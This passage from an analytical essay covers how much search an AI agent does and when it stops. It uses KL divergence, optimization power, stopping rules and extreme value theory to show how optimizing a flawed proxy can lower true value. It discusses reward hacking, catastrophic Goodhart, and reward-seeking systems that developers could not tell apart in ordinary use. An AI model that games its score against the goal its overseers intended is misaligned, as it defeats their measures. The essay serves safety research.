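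The clinic example shows this in two dimensions. During an outbreak, an hour of cleaning does twice as much good as an hour of treatment, so the true value of a schedule with t hours of treatment and c hours of cleaning is t + 2c. The director's proxy reverses the weights and is 2t + c. Training starts from 20 hours of each, with 60 hours unused, and adds two hours of treatment for each hour of cleaning because that raises the proxy fastest. When all the hours are used, the schedule has 60 hours of treatment and 40 of cleaning, and the true value has risen from 60 to 140. After that, the proxy can rise only if treatment replaces cleaning. Replacing all the cleaning raises the proxy from 160 to 200 but lowers the true value to 100.

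To use the stopping rule, a designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below

sin(θ) × the length of the proxy's vector

Past that point, some reward within θ of the proxy would be falling, and the designer can't rule out that it is the true one. In the clinic, the angle is about 37 degrees and the threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance at first and 0.71 after the hours run out, so training stops at the corner of the fall, with a true value of 140. If the director had wrongly believed the angle was at most 10 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.39 and training would have continued to the bad schedule.

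Karwowski and colleagues tried this on thousands of small simulated problems, such as finding a path across a grid. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, and the rule prevented the fall in all of them. But stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of problem. This is because the rule stops training as soon as any plausible true reward would fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

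The angle is hard to estimate for a large language model, and newer proposals monitor for the harm directly. *EvalStop* (2026) recommends testing the model on separate tasks during training, stopping after several declines in a row, and going back to the best saved version. In a simulation of many training jobs, this rule cut short 1.5% of the healthy ones, compared with about 65% for a rule that stopped at a fixed level of progress. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies legal reasoning, tracks the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a moving window. A value near 1 is healthy, and a drift towards zero or below means that the proxy no longer tracks the true reward.

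Both methods replace the angle with a second measure that developers trust more than the proxy. That is realistic when good judgments exist but cost too much to use at every training step, as with expert lawyers, but less realistic for harms that take years to appear. The tests can also become less reliable if a developer runs hundreds of training jobs and keeps the versions that score best on the separate tasks, because the developer is then selecting on those tasks too.

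## How to measure the amount of search behind a choice

People who disagree about bounded search disagree about what counts as search, when an agent stops, how far a search of a given size reaches, how rare harmful options are, and whether more capable systems search more widely. What counts as search comes first, because nobody can say that an agent searches only a little without some way to measure it. Counting the options an agent examines isn't enough, since the Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment while comparing only a small fraction of the possible assignments.

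### Optimization power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a measure that depends on how good the result is and ignores how the agent got there. Take the share of all options that are at least as good as the one the agent reached. Then

optimization power = log₂(1 / share of options at least as good)

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, reaching the second-best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits, because a quarter of the outcomes are at least that good. The wiki page *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky revised in May 2026, gives 19.9 bits for a one-in-a-million result. The Hungarian algorithm's assignment of 50 workers counts as about 214 bits.

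The number of bits depends on what would have happened without optimization. Suppose the clinic's program schedules 95 hours of treatment. If the alternative is to pick evenly among all the ways to divide 100 hours, one schedule in 8,000 has at least that much treatment, so the program's choice counts as 13 bits. If the alternative is to ask a manager, and one manager in ten would write such a schedule, the same choice counts as 3.3 bits. Yudkowsky noted that people make a similar adjustment without realizing it when they give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find it.

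A single result can also be lucky. A gambler who bets on one number at roulette and wins has achieved a 5.2-bit result without any search. One commenter complained that the measure ignores the number of trials, and another asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth, which also helps people reach unlikely goals. Years later, a commenter suggested separating "power", meaning how improbable the result is, from "effort", meaning the work that went into it. The two can differ greatly because a problem that is very hard for one kind of search may be trivial for another.

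### The divergence of best-of-n

KL divergence takes account of everything an agent might choose instead of a single result, so it isn't fooled by luck. For best-of-n, the usual formula is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is nearly exact when each option is rare. It has a short derivation. Rank the options by score and give each a percentile v between 0 and 1. One draw from the base distribution is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n draws lands below v only if all n draws do, which has probability vⁿ, so selection makes percentile v n·vⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor:

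ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln v) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

because ln v averages −1/n for the best of n draws.

For n = 100 this comes to 3.6 nats, and for n = 1,000,000 to 12.8, so ten thousand times as much search adds only 9.2 nats. These figures are averages over what the agent chooses. The maximum for any one option is ln n, because best-of-n can make an option at most n times as likely. That maximum is also the limiting case of a family of bounds that Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

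Beirami and colleagues consider a satisficer that keeps drawing options until one meets a set standard. If a fraction w of draws would meet it, the KL divergence of the agent's choices from its base distribution is ln(1/w) nats. This is Yudkowsky's measure of how demanding the standard is, in nats instead of bits. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the same result and treats KL divergence as a measure of how much optimization has taken place. An agent that accepts anything in the top 1% needs 100 draws on average and chooses options with the same probabilities as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. To judge how much a satisficer searches, one therefore needs to know its standard.

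An agent's behaviour doesn't always change smoothly as it takes more draws. Beirami and colleagues describe a model with five possible outputs. The best one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing on each draw, and the other four are equally common. After a few dozen draws, the agent nearly always returns the second-best output, which puts it about 1.4 nats from the base distribution. Hundreds more draws change very little. At around 10,000 draws, it begins to find the best output, and the divergence climbs towards 9.2 nats. Someone who tested the agent with only 500 draws might wrongly conclude that more draws wouldn't improve its output.

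### Ten options at each of 100 steps

Suppose an agent carries out a task in 100 steps and takes the best of 10 options at each step. The best of 10 is 1.40 nats from the base distribution, and the divergences of successive steps add up, so the whole course of action can be 140 nats away even though the agent examines only 1,000 options.

Beirami and colleagues prove this bound for language models that write an answer in blocks and choose among several versions of each block. They remark that such a model in effect scores an exponentially large number of complete answers. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that best-of-n, which draws complete sequences, needs about e^D of them to reach a divergence of D nats. For 140 nats, that is about 10^61 complete plans.

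| Way of choosing | Options examined | Nats from the base distribution |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | 1 | 0 |
| Best of 100 | 100 | 3.6 |
| First draw in the top 1% | 100 on average | 4.6 |
| Best of a million | 1,000,000 | 12.8 |
| Best of 10 at each of 100 steps | 1,000 | up to 140 |

Whether this agent searches a little or an enormous amount depends on the source of the harm. If the danger is a single terrible option that comes up once in a billion draws, the right measure of search is the 1,000 options it draws, and the agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the terrible one.

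The danger might instead come from a combination of fairly ordinary steps. Suppose half the options at every step cut a small corner, and cutting corners raises the score. Someone choosing at random would cut a corner at all 100 steps about once in 10^30 attempts. The agent avoids cutting a corner at a given step only if none of its 10 options cuts one, which happens once in 1,024 steps, so it cuts a corner at all 100 steps in 91% of attempts. An observer who checked a single step would see the agent choose among ten unremarkable options.

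*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports on a method that writes 16 tokens at a time and picks the best of several candidates for each block. The bound on divergence from the original model was 2.9 nats with two candidates per block and 27.7 nats with 16. Choosing the best of 16 complete answers would have moved the model at most 1.8 nats. *CoDe* (2025) gives the same kind of formula for image generators that remove noise in many steps. It multiplies the bound for one choice by the number of choices, so choosing twice as often doubles the total bound.

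Moving a long way doesn't guarantee finding anything good. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a problem in which a step-by-step search discards the best answers early, even though the scores that guide it contain no estimation errors. When answers are 40 steps long, a search that keeps half a million partial answers at each step still loses every good one by step 20 and ends with a reward of about two in a million.

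### When the errors of many steps add up

Choosing at every step also gives errors in the score more chances to affect the result. Suppose the 10 options at each step are equally good, but each score has a random error of about one point. If the agent picked at random, the errors would mostly cancel, leaving a total error of around 10 points in either direction after 100 steps. If it always picks the option with the highest score, it picks the one with the highest error. That score is about 1.54 points too high on average, so after 100 steps the agent overrates its plan by about 154 points.

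Some errors do cancel. If the score overrates all 10 options equally, the agent's choice doesn't change. Feedback can also correct an error before it builds up, if the objective measures the damage. If the clinic's program underestimates how long appointments take, the clinic sees fewer patients than predicted, and the program can adjust the next day's schedule. But if the program skips cleaning, dirt accumulates without reducing the number of patients until there is an outbreak, so the program gets no earlier signal to adjust.

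Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested how much the quality of the score matters. They had three language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, reason through 5,975 questions step by step. In the widest search, a model kept four lines of reasoning and wrote four continuations of each, so it chose among 16 candidates at every step. When the score was the model's own confidence in its text, this search lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for one model and 3.9 for another, and made no difference to the third. When a separate model trained to check reasoning steps did the scoring, the same amount of search raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

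### Search outside the single decision

Counting only the five plans an agent considers per decision leaves out search that happens elsewhere, most of all in training. The model that Sun and colleagues trained on robot-sorting puzzles does no search when it answers if the baseline is its own usual behavior, but its behavior has changed a great deal if the baseline is the model before all its training attempts.

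Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Their largest best-of-n experiment used 60,000 draws and reached a KL divergence of only about 10 nats from the original model. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for a similar improvement in the score. They concluded that KL divergence is a good measure of the amount of optimization within one method but a bad way to compare methods. Training can change a model in ways unrelated to the score, which adds divergence without adding optimization. A very small change can also alter behaviour substantially if it is well targeted.

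Long reasoning adds more search. If a model compares several approaches to each part of a long task, its choices multiply as in the 100-step example.

Running many copies of an agent can also add search, depending on how their results are used. Suppose 10,000 copies each take the best of 100 plans. If someone then uses only the highest-scoring plan, that plan is the best of a million, and the divergence rises from 3.6 nats to 12.8. If every copy acts on its own plan, each choice stays at 3.6 nats, but there are 10,000 choices that could go wrong.

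People also search when they try several versions of a system and keep the one that scores best. In *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025), a program rewrote a model's instructions and kept the versions that did best on practice examples. The search kept only two versions at a time and ran for two rounds, yet the gains didn't always carry over to new examples. One explanation in the paper is that the search favoured instructions that happened to suit the practice examples.

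Markets do something similar over years. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having a slow outer process, such as bankruptcy, that selects among organizations with faster ways of planning. Bankruptcy depends on real results, so it can remove firms misled by their own internal measures. But it could also favour clinics that skip cleaning, if patients choose by waiting time and can't see the dirt.

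### Comparing options and steering once

Some systems reach unlikely results without comparing any options. Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the word "optimizer" covers two different kinds of process. A selection process generates and evaluates options one after another, then outputs one of them, and only that final output matters. A control process gets a single path through the world. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which adjusts its course as it flies and can't go back to try a different one. Thermostats and plants are also controllers.

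A selection process's power is fairly straightforward to measure, because one can list its options and compare the one it picks with a random one. A controller takes only one path, so measuring its power means deciding which other paths it might have taken. A missile that hits a small target may score many bits on Yudkowsky's measure, even if it never compared two courses.

Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller during a game, since it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by search. Designers often use search to produce controllers, such as by training a network to steer a robot. Every efficient search also contains something like a controller, which chooses what to evaluate next and can't recover the time spent on a bad choice. Demski was unsure where to draw the line and suggested that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a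 system rather than two types of system.

Limiting the number of options a system compares would not stop a controller from going wrong, because a controller doesn't compare any. A thermostat with its sensor beside a cold window will overheat the room without considering alternatives. Demski thought that a powerful controller could likewise be badly misaligned, though not by planning to deceive people.

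### Between one draw and the argmax

For a system that compares options, divergence from the base distribution gives a scale. A single draw from that distribution has a divergence of zero, and an agent that always picks the argmax has a divergence of ln(1/p), where p is the probability of drawing the argmax in one try. With 10 possible commands at each of 20 steps and every plan equally likely, always picking the argmax gives 46 nats. Picking the best of a million complete plans gives 12.8 nats, more than a quarter of that, although the agent has examined only one plan in 10^14. An agent that takes the best of 10 random commands at each step reaches about 27 nats after examining 200 commands.

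A system's place on this scale depends on the base distribution, and it doesn't show whether the options were good to begin with. One draw from an expert's habits may be better than the best of a million random plans, even though the expert's draw scores zero and the best random plan scores 12.8 nats. The scale also doesn't show whether the system has moved towards anything harmful. A model that starts answering in French has moved very far from an English-speaking base model, perhaps without doing any damage.

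If the amount of search is small enough that selection can't make any complete course of action much more likely than it was before selection, a very rare catastrophe stays rare, as with a quantilizer. A large divergence between the distributions before and after selection removes that guarantee, but it doesn't show that the system is dangerous.

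## When a rational agent stops searching

Designers don't always set how long an agent searches before choosing. The agent can decide whether to examine another option, and if thinking uses time or other resources it values, it has a reason to stop. This helps keep it away from extreme solutions only while thinking continues to use a lot of those resources, or if the agent has another reason to stop.

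### What a computation is worth

Metareasoning means deciding how much to think, and about what, before acting. The statistician I. J. Good argued that a rational agent should account for the time and effort that thinking takes. He called this "type 2" rationality, to distinguish it from "type 1", which maximizes expected value as if thinking took no time or effort.

Russell and Wefald turned Good's idea into a working program in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treating each step of a game program's search as a decision about whether its benefits justified the computation. Their Othello program soundly beat one that used a standard search method and examined significantly fewer positions, though both evaluated positions in the same way.

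In 1991 Russell and Wefald gave a general definition of the value of a computation. In its simplest form it is

value of a computation = expected value of the best action after it − expected value of the best action now − cost

*Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the full version, in which the improvement and the cost also include those from any further computations the agent would do. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops thinking and acts.

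Suppose the clinic's program has a schedule that treats 130 patients, and another hour of computing has a 10% chance of finding one that treats 150. The expected improvement is two patients, so the program should continue if an hour of computing costs as much as treating one patient and stop if it costs as much as treating three. A computation that can't change the decision is worth nothing, such as working out the exact margin between two schedules when the program has already established which is better.

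The definition assumes that thinking has no effects outside the agent, which is often false for current systems. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) weighs benefits against drawbacks in this way for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It points out that such an agent may have to act to learn something. A tool can both return information and change a file, so the search itself can do damage before the agent has chosen a plan.

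### A stopping rule for repeated draws

Suppose an agent draws options from its base distribution, pays c for each draw and can always go back to the best option so far. Let F(x) be the probability that a draw scores x or less. If the best option so far scores z, another draw helps only if it scores more than z. To find the average improvement, divide the scores above z into thin slices. A draw gains the slice at x only if it scores above x, which has probability 1 − F(x). Adding up the slices gives the average improvement, and the agent is indifferent between stopping and drawing again when this equals the cost:

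c = ∫ (1 − F(x)) dx, from x = z upward

The agent should keep drawing while its best score is below this z and stop once its best score is above z. It doesn't have to plan several draws ahead. Its best score can only rise, so if one more draw isn't worthwhile now, no later draw will be either.

The rule is easy to work out when scores follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, where the chance of scoring above x is e^−x. The integral is then e^−z, so

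z = ln(1/c)

Each draw has a probability e^−z = c of beating this standard, so the agent needs 1/c draws on average. If each draw subtracts 0.1 from the agent's final value, the agent accepts anything above 2.3 and makes about 10 draws. If each draw subtracts 0.0001, its standard is 9.2 and it makes about 10,000.

Like Simon's house seller, this agent takes the first option that meets a set standard, but its standard comes from maximizing the score minus the cost of search. Satisficing of this kind is therefore a form of optimizing. The standard rises when the cost of a draw falls or the stakes increase. Multiplying every score by 1,000 has the same effect on the agent's choices as dividing the cost of a draw by 1,000.

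Falling computing prices weaken the hope that agents will stop early because deliberation is costly. If scores are exponentially distributed and each draw costs c, the agent picks from the top fraction c of its base distribution, as a quantilizer with q = c would. Suppose one option in a billion is harmful and the harmful ones score highest. The probability that the agent chooses a harmful option is then one in 100 million if c is 0.1, one in 100,000 if c is 0.0001, and 1 if c is one billionth. A quantilizer's designers can keep q fixed, but this agent's equivalent of q falls as computing gets cheaper.

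How much more an agent searches when draws get cheaper depends on how common very high scores are. In each row of this table the average score is 1:

| Distribution of scores | Standard and average draws, c = 0.1 | Standard and average draws, c = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 2 | 1.4, after 3 draws | 1.98, after 100 draws |
| Exponential | 2.3, after 10 draws | 9.2, after 10,000 draws |
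| Heavy-tailed: chance of beating x is 1/(4x²), for x above ½ | 2.5, after 25 draws | 2,500, after 25 million draws |

When scores have a ceiling, the agent soon gets close to it and has little reason to continue. But if very high scores are possible and just uncommon, an agent that needs a thousandth of the resources for each draw will make a million times as many draws.

A commenter on Turner's work worried that an AI that doesn't pick the argmax would lose to one that does. Turner thought this was backwards, because exhaustive search wastes computation. Under the stopping rule, both are partly right. With exponential scores and a penalty of 0.0001 per draw, an agent that uses the right standard averages 9.2 after penalties. One that always makes a million draws finds an option worth about 14.4 but incurs a penalty of 100. One that keeps the standard of 2.3, which was right when the penalty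 per draw was larger, averages only 3.3. Competition would therefore eliminate both agents that search without limit and agents that still stop as early as they did when the penalty was larger.

### Why long shots come first

Real options have different distributions of rewards. Some lines of thought reliably give modest results and others have a small chance of a large one, so an agent has to choose which to investigate first. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for a set of closed boxes. Each box has its own opening cost and its own known distribution of possible rewards, and the searcher keeps only the best reward it finds.

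Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, which is the z from the stopping rule, calculated for that box alone. The searcher opens boxes from the highest reservation price to the lowest and stops when the best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

His example is a company that could develop either of two cheaper production processes. Alpha would save 100 or 55, with equal probability, and research on it costs 15 and takes one period. Omega has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing, and research on it costs 20 and takes two periods. With interest at 10% per period, researching alpha alone has an expected value of 55.5, compared with 19.7 for omega alone. The company should still start with omega, because its reservation price is about 58 and alpha's is about 56. Starting with omega has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting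 with alpha.

Omega comes first because a big success would end the search, while a failure still leaves alpha available. For a box that contains a reward R with probability p and is otherwise empty, ignoring delay, the reservation price is

z = R − c/p

Suppose a familiar plan has a 90% chance of saving the clinic 100 hours, a strange one has a 1% chance of saving 1,000, and each takes 5 hours to investigate. Investigating only the familiar plan gains 85 hours on average, and investigating only the strange one gains 5. But the familiar plan's reservation price is about 94 hours and the strange plan's is 500, so the program should investigate the strange plan first. The strange plan is worth investigating even after the familiar one has succeeded.

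This weakens the expectation that efficient agents will stick to typical plans. A reservation price also doesn't depend on how bad the poor outcomes in a box are, since a searcher who finds something bad can reject it. That makes sense if opening the box reveals everything that matters, but a searcher that sees only a proxy score can't reject an outcome for a harm the score leaves out.

Weitzman's rule doesn't rule out the typical-plans objection, because it ranks boxes that the searcher already knows about, with known odds. It can't help with a plan that never comes to mind. Weitzman also notes that his model omits risk aversion and learning about related boxes.

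### How long people think

People seem to stop searching very early. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) describes an analysis of more than 100 people who had learned to sort objects into two categories. An ideal reasoner would have averaged over all the rules that fitted the examples, but each person's answers looked as if they had picked only one or a few rules, with likelier rules picked more often.

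Vul and colleagues calculated whether this could be sensible. Suppose you can take either a bridge or a tunnel to the airport. You picture one possible state of the traffic, with likelier states coming to mind more often, and note which route would be faster. You can repeat this several times and take the route that is faster most often. If the bridge is faster with probability p, a perfect reasoner picks the route more likely to be faster and is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.

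If every value of p is equally likely, a random guess is right 50% of the time and perfect reasoning is right 75% of the time. Picturing the traffic once raises accuracy to about 67%, which is most of the possible gain. Picturing it three times gives 70%, and five times about 71%.

Extra samples also take time that could go into other decisions. Suppose a correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Vul and colleagues found that one sample per decision earns the most over time if carrying out an action takes less than about 10 times as long as drawing a sample. If sampling takes no time, the best number of samples is unlimited. The best number also rises with the number of alternatives, reaching 75 in the range they tested, but one sample was still best over a wide range of ratios of action time to sampling time.

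Vul and colleagues then looked for evidence that people think more when more is at stake. In a common laboratory task, people repeatedly guess which of two options will pay off. If one option pays off 70% of the time, someone who always chooses it will be right 70% of the time. But people often choose it on only about 70% of trials, which makes them right 58% of the time. Someone who took one sample per decision would choose the same way. Across 25 studies of such tasks, Vul and colleagues estimated the number of samples behind people's choices and compared it with how much money people could gain by always choosing the better option. The correlation was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81).

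The studies differed in other ways, and the stakes were only cents, so this is modest evidence that people follow something like the stopping rule. The samples in this work are also possible states of the world that help a person judge two given options, rather than new plans. The argument for quick decisions is about average earnings over many decisions, so it doesn't cover a decision in which one mistake could end the series.

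Vul and colleagues' analysis is part of a wider programme that treats apparent irrationality as a good use of limited time and brainpower. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) argue in *Resource-rational analysis* that such models can reconcile people's most impressive mental abilities with their seemingly irrational behaviour.

Extreme events come to mind more easily than their frequency justifies. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that this bias may be a rational use of limited thinking. Suppose a gamble pays $1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses $5,000 in the other, for an average loss of about $4. Someone who imagines five outcomes, sampled at their true frequencies, will miss the big loss 99.5% of the time and accept the gamble. Someone who always imagines the big loss, then adjusts for how rare it is, will refuse.

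An agent that thinks only briefly can still consider extreme outcomes. The habit of considering them protects an agent that sees the harm in such an outcome, but if the agent's score counts that outcome as a large gain, the habit draws its attention there. People don't always have this habit. When they learn about gambles by trying them instead of reading the odds, they tend to give rare outcomes too little weight, partly because a small number of trials often includes no rare outcomes.

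### Deciding how long to decide

Deciding whether a computation is worth doing also takes computation. An agent that had to justify every computation with another one first would never start, so metareasoning seems to lead to an infinite regress.

One answer is to estimate the value of each computation roughly, as if it were the last one before acting. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best possible sequence of computations is intractable, but that agents using this short-sighted metareasoning have outperformed agents that use none. Russell and Wefald's Othello program made the same simplification and won, although they showed that the simplification can't be right in general.

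Looking only one step ahead fails when two computations are useful only together. Suppose a plan gains 10 if two assumptions are both true and loses 20 otherwise, and each assumption has an even chance of being true. Checking one assumption takes effort worth 0.5 and can't change the decision, because even if the assumption holds, the plan loses 5 on average. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore checks neither. It stops too early, because checking one and then, if it holds, the other would take effort worth 0.75 on average and gain 2.5. Looking one step ahead does give exactly the right answer when the agent draws repeatedly from one distribution.

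Another answer is that the regress ends because designers, evolution or training settled the stopping rule before the agent had to decide. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, reject perfect rationality as a standard because no real machine could meet it. They ask instead which program would do best overall on a given machine in a given environment. That program may follow a crude stopping rule without justifying it at the time.

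*Learning to select computations* treats the choice of what to think about as a game that a system can learn to play. The system's current beliefs are the position, and its possible computations are the moves. Every computation carries a penalty, and when the system stops thinking, it takes the action that looks best. A system that has learned this game can stop at a good time without calculating how long to think, much as Millidge's amortized optimizers produce good answers without searching for them.

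*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies Russell and Wefald's definition to language models. It says a good reasoner should respond quickly when a driver has to avoid a sudden obstacle and slowly when someone is choosing how to invest for retirement. During training, developers can set the penalty for computation that the definition requires. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and every 1,000 tokens subtract 0.01. The model should then write another 1,000 tokens only if they raise its chance of being right by more than one percentage point. If the penalty is 0.001, any increase above a tenth of a percentage point is enough.

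If training rewards correct answers and doesn't penalize token use, the model has no reason to stop while more reasoning still helps. In Zhang and colleagues' mathematics experiment, for example, the answers doubled in length. If a model learns to stop through this kind of training, its stopping point depends on the penalties its developers set. Those penalties usually cover computing and delay, and they cover harm to other people only if somebody adds it.

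### Stopping when search is free

Turner made a stronger claim, that a reflective agent would turn down exhaustive search because it would wrongly rate some plans highly. If he is right, an agent with plenty of computing power would still have a reason to stop searching. We can test the claim with a small model that separates an option's score from its value, meaning how well the option serves the agent's own goal.

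Suppose 90% of the plans an agent draws have a score and a value of 5, and nearly all the rest have a score and a value of 8. One plan in a million is a trick, with a score of 100 and a value of −1,000. The agent makes n free draws and takes the plan with the highest score:

| Free draws | Average score of the chosen plan | Average value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
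| 55 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 66 | −629 |

Turner's claim holds for an agent that cares about value and knows these odds. It should stop after 55 draws, even though more draws would use no resources, because by then it has almost certainly found a plan worth 8. Another draw could add little value but might turn up a trick.

If the score is the agent's goal, the trick is the best plan. Each extra draw raises the agent's expected score, so it has no reason to stop if draws use no resources. If draws do use resources, it might still stop early. Once it has a plan that scores 8, another draw has a one-in-a-million chance of gaining 92, an expected gain of about 0.0001. If the resources for a draw were worth more to the agent than that gain, it would stop and act on a good plan, much like the agent that cares about value. The two agents would behave differently only if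 computing a draw took few enough resources.

Knowing that scores contain errors isn't enough to justify stopping. Suppose the plans' true values and the errors in their scores are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. A plan that scores 6 points above average is then only 3 points better than average, on average. But a plan that scores 8 points above average is 4 points better, so it is still the better choice, and considering more plans still helps if it takes no extra time or resources. Even then, more search becomes harmful when the highest scores come mostly from errors, as may have happened when Dalal and colleagues' models used their own confidence to score reasoning steps.

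Even then, an agent could correct its scores instead of stopping early. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of an ideal agent's decision, because the agent can take the information into account correctly or ignore it. An agent that knows every score of 100 is a trick can discard those plans and search without limit. If some plans that score 100 really are worth 100, it should accept a plan with that score only if there are at least 11 such plans for every trick. Stopping early is therefore a precaution for agents that can't correct their scores this well, which probably includes every real agent.

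Good's result also assumes that looking at an option does no harm. The most worrying plans Turner describes break this assumption, because they would manipulate whoever thought them through. Weitzman's model can represent this danger, since it allows investigating a box to cause a catastrophic accident that ends the search and wipes out the rewards. Suppose scores are exponential and each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of such an accident but no other downside. The agent should then stop at a score of about 11.4, after roughly 81,000 draws. It accepts about an 8% chance of an accident because it can lose only a reward of about 11.4. If it thought an accident would also subtract 1,000 from its reward, it would stop at about 6.9, after roughly 1,000 draws, with a 0.1% chance of an accident.

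All of this depends on the agent treating the difference between score and value as an error, which it can do only where the two differ under its own goal. Shah's quartz-making AI would guard against being fooled about transparent rocks as carefully as a diamond-making AI would about diamonds, but it would have no reason to avoid quartz. Turner argued, correctly, that an agent with slightly different values from its makers isn't searching for the points where those values differ, just as a child who likes mocha isn't trying to frustrate a parent who likes lattes. But the agent also has no reason to stop when it reaches such a point.

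Training could also produce agents whose goal is the score itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking "a natural hypothesis" because the goal is simple and doesn't require extra reasoning about means and ends. *Fitness-Seekers* also describes systems that seek the return on a single action instead of the reward for a whole episode. These systems might be less likely to try to take over, but they would typically behave just like reward-seekers, so developers couldn't tell the two apart through ordinary use.

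## How far a limited search reaches into the tail of a flawed measure

An agent that stops after 1,000 options still acts on the highest-scoring of the 1,000. The risk depends on how extreme that option is likely to be and how much of its score comes from error in the measure rather than real merit. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many draws, helps estimate both.

### How quickly the best score grows

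The average of many independent draws usually follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), almost regardless of how the individual draws are distributed. A similar result holds for the largest draw. If the largest of N draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution as N grows, that distribution follows one of three laws. Scores with a ceiling usually lead to the Weibull law. Scores whose chance of exceeding x falls like a power of x, such as 1/x², lead to the Fréchet law. Most familiar distributions between these, including the normal and the exponential, lead to the Gumbel law.

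As a rough rule, the best of N draws usually lands near the score that one draw in N exceeds. If the chance of exceeding x is e^−x, setting it equal to 1/N gives x = ln N. For a Pareto distribution, where the chance is 1/x^a, the same step gives x = N^(1/a). The normal distribution has no exact formula for x, but √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean is a slight overestimate.

| Distribution of scores | One draw in 100 exceeds | One in 1,000 | One in 1,000,000 |
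|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| Normal (in standard deviations) | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Exponential | 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |

The best of a million normal draws averages about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, slightly higher than the figure in the table. Going from 1,000 draws to a million adds less than two standard deviations to the best normal score, doubles the best exponential score and multiplies the best Pareto score by 32. So we can infer little about how extreme an agent's choice will be from the fact that it considers only 1,000 options, unless we also know the shape of the tail.

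A tail is heavy if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. Pareto tails are heavy, but some lighter tails are too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies tails that fall like e^−(x^θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. The best of N draws then grows like (ln N)^(1/θ). With θ = ½, the best of a million draws is around 190, compared with 14 for the exponential and 1,000 for the Pareto.

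### Why a very high score can mean very little

An option's score is its true value plus an error. A high score can come from either one, and the shape of the tail of the error distribution determines which is the more likely cause.

Suppose an agent draws plans, half of which work and have a value of 1, and half of which fail and have a value of 0. Each plan's score is its value plus an error that is independent of the value. To score 10, a working plan needs an error of 9 and a failing plan needs an error of 10. The chance that a plan scoring 10 works therefore depends on how much more common errors of 9 are than errors of 10.

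With normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1, errors of 9 are about 13,000 times as common as errors of 10, so the plan almost certainly works. With exponential errors that average 1, each extra point makes an error 2.7 times rarer, so the odds that the plan works are 2.7 to 1 at every high score. With Pareto errors (a = 2), errors of 9 are only 1.4 times as common as errors of 10, and errors of 99 are barely more common than errors of 100.

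| Score | Chance the plan works: normal errors | Exponential errors | Pareto errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

An agent that searches more tends to find higher-scoring plans, which are further down the table. With Pareto errors, a plan picked at random has a 50% chance of success, and the higher-scoring of two plans has a 67% chance. The highest-scoring of 10,000 plans, which typically scores around 100, has about a 51% chance, so the agent does 10,000 times as much work as picking at random for almost no benefit.

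Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that the effect of more search depends on how the errors are distributed, for values that have an upper and a lower limit and errors that are independent of those values. With normal errors, search approaches the best possible value. With exponential-type errors, the benefit levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, the agent eventually returns to the average of its base distribution.

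Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved related results for values with no upper limit. They consider an agent that picks at random from the options that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent and their tail is lighter than any exponential, as with normal errors, the average true value of the agent's pick grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the values have a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of the pick falls back to the average across all options. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

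They note that such an agent could be a satisficer. If its standard is very high, it gains as little from its selection as a maximizer would.

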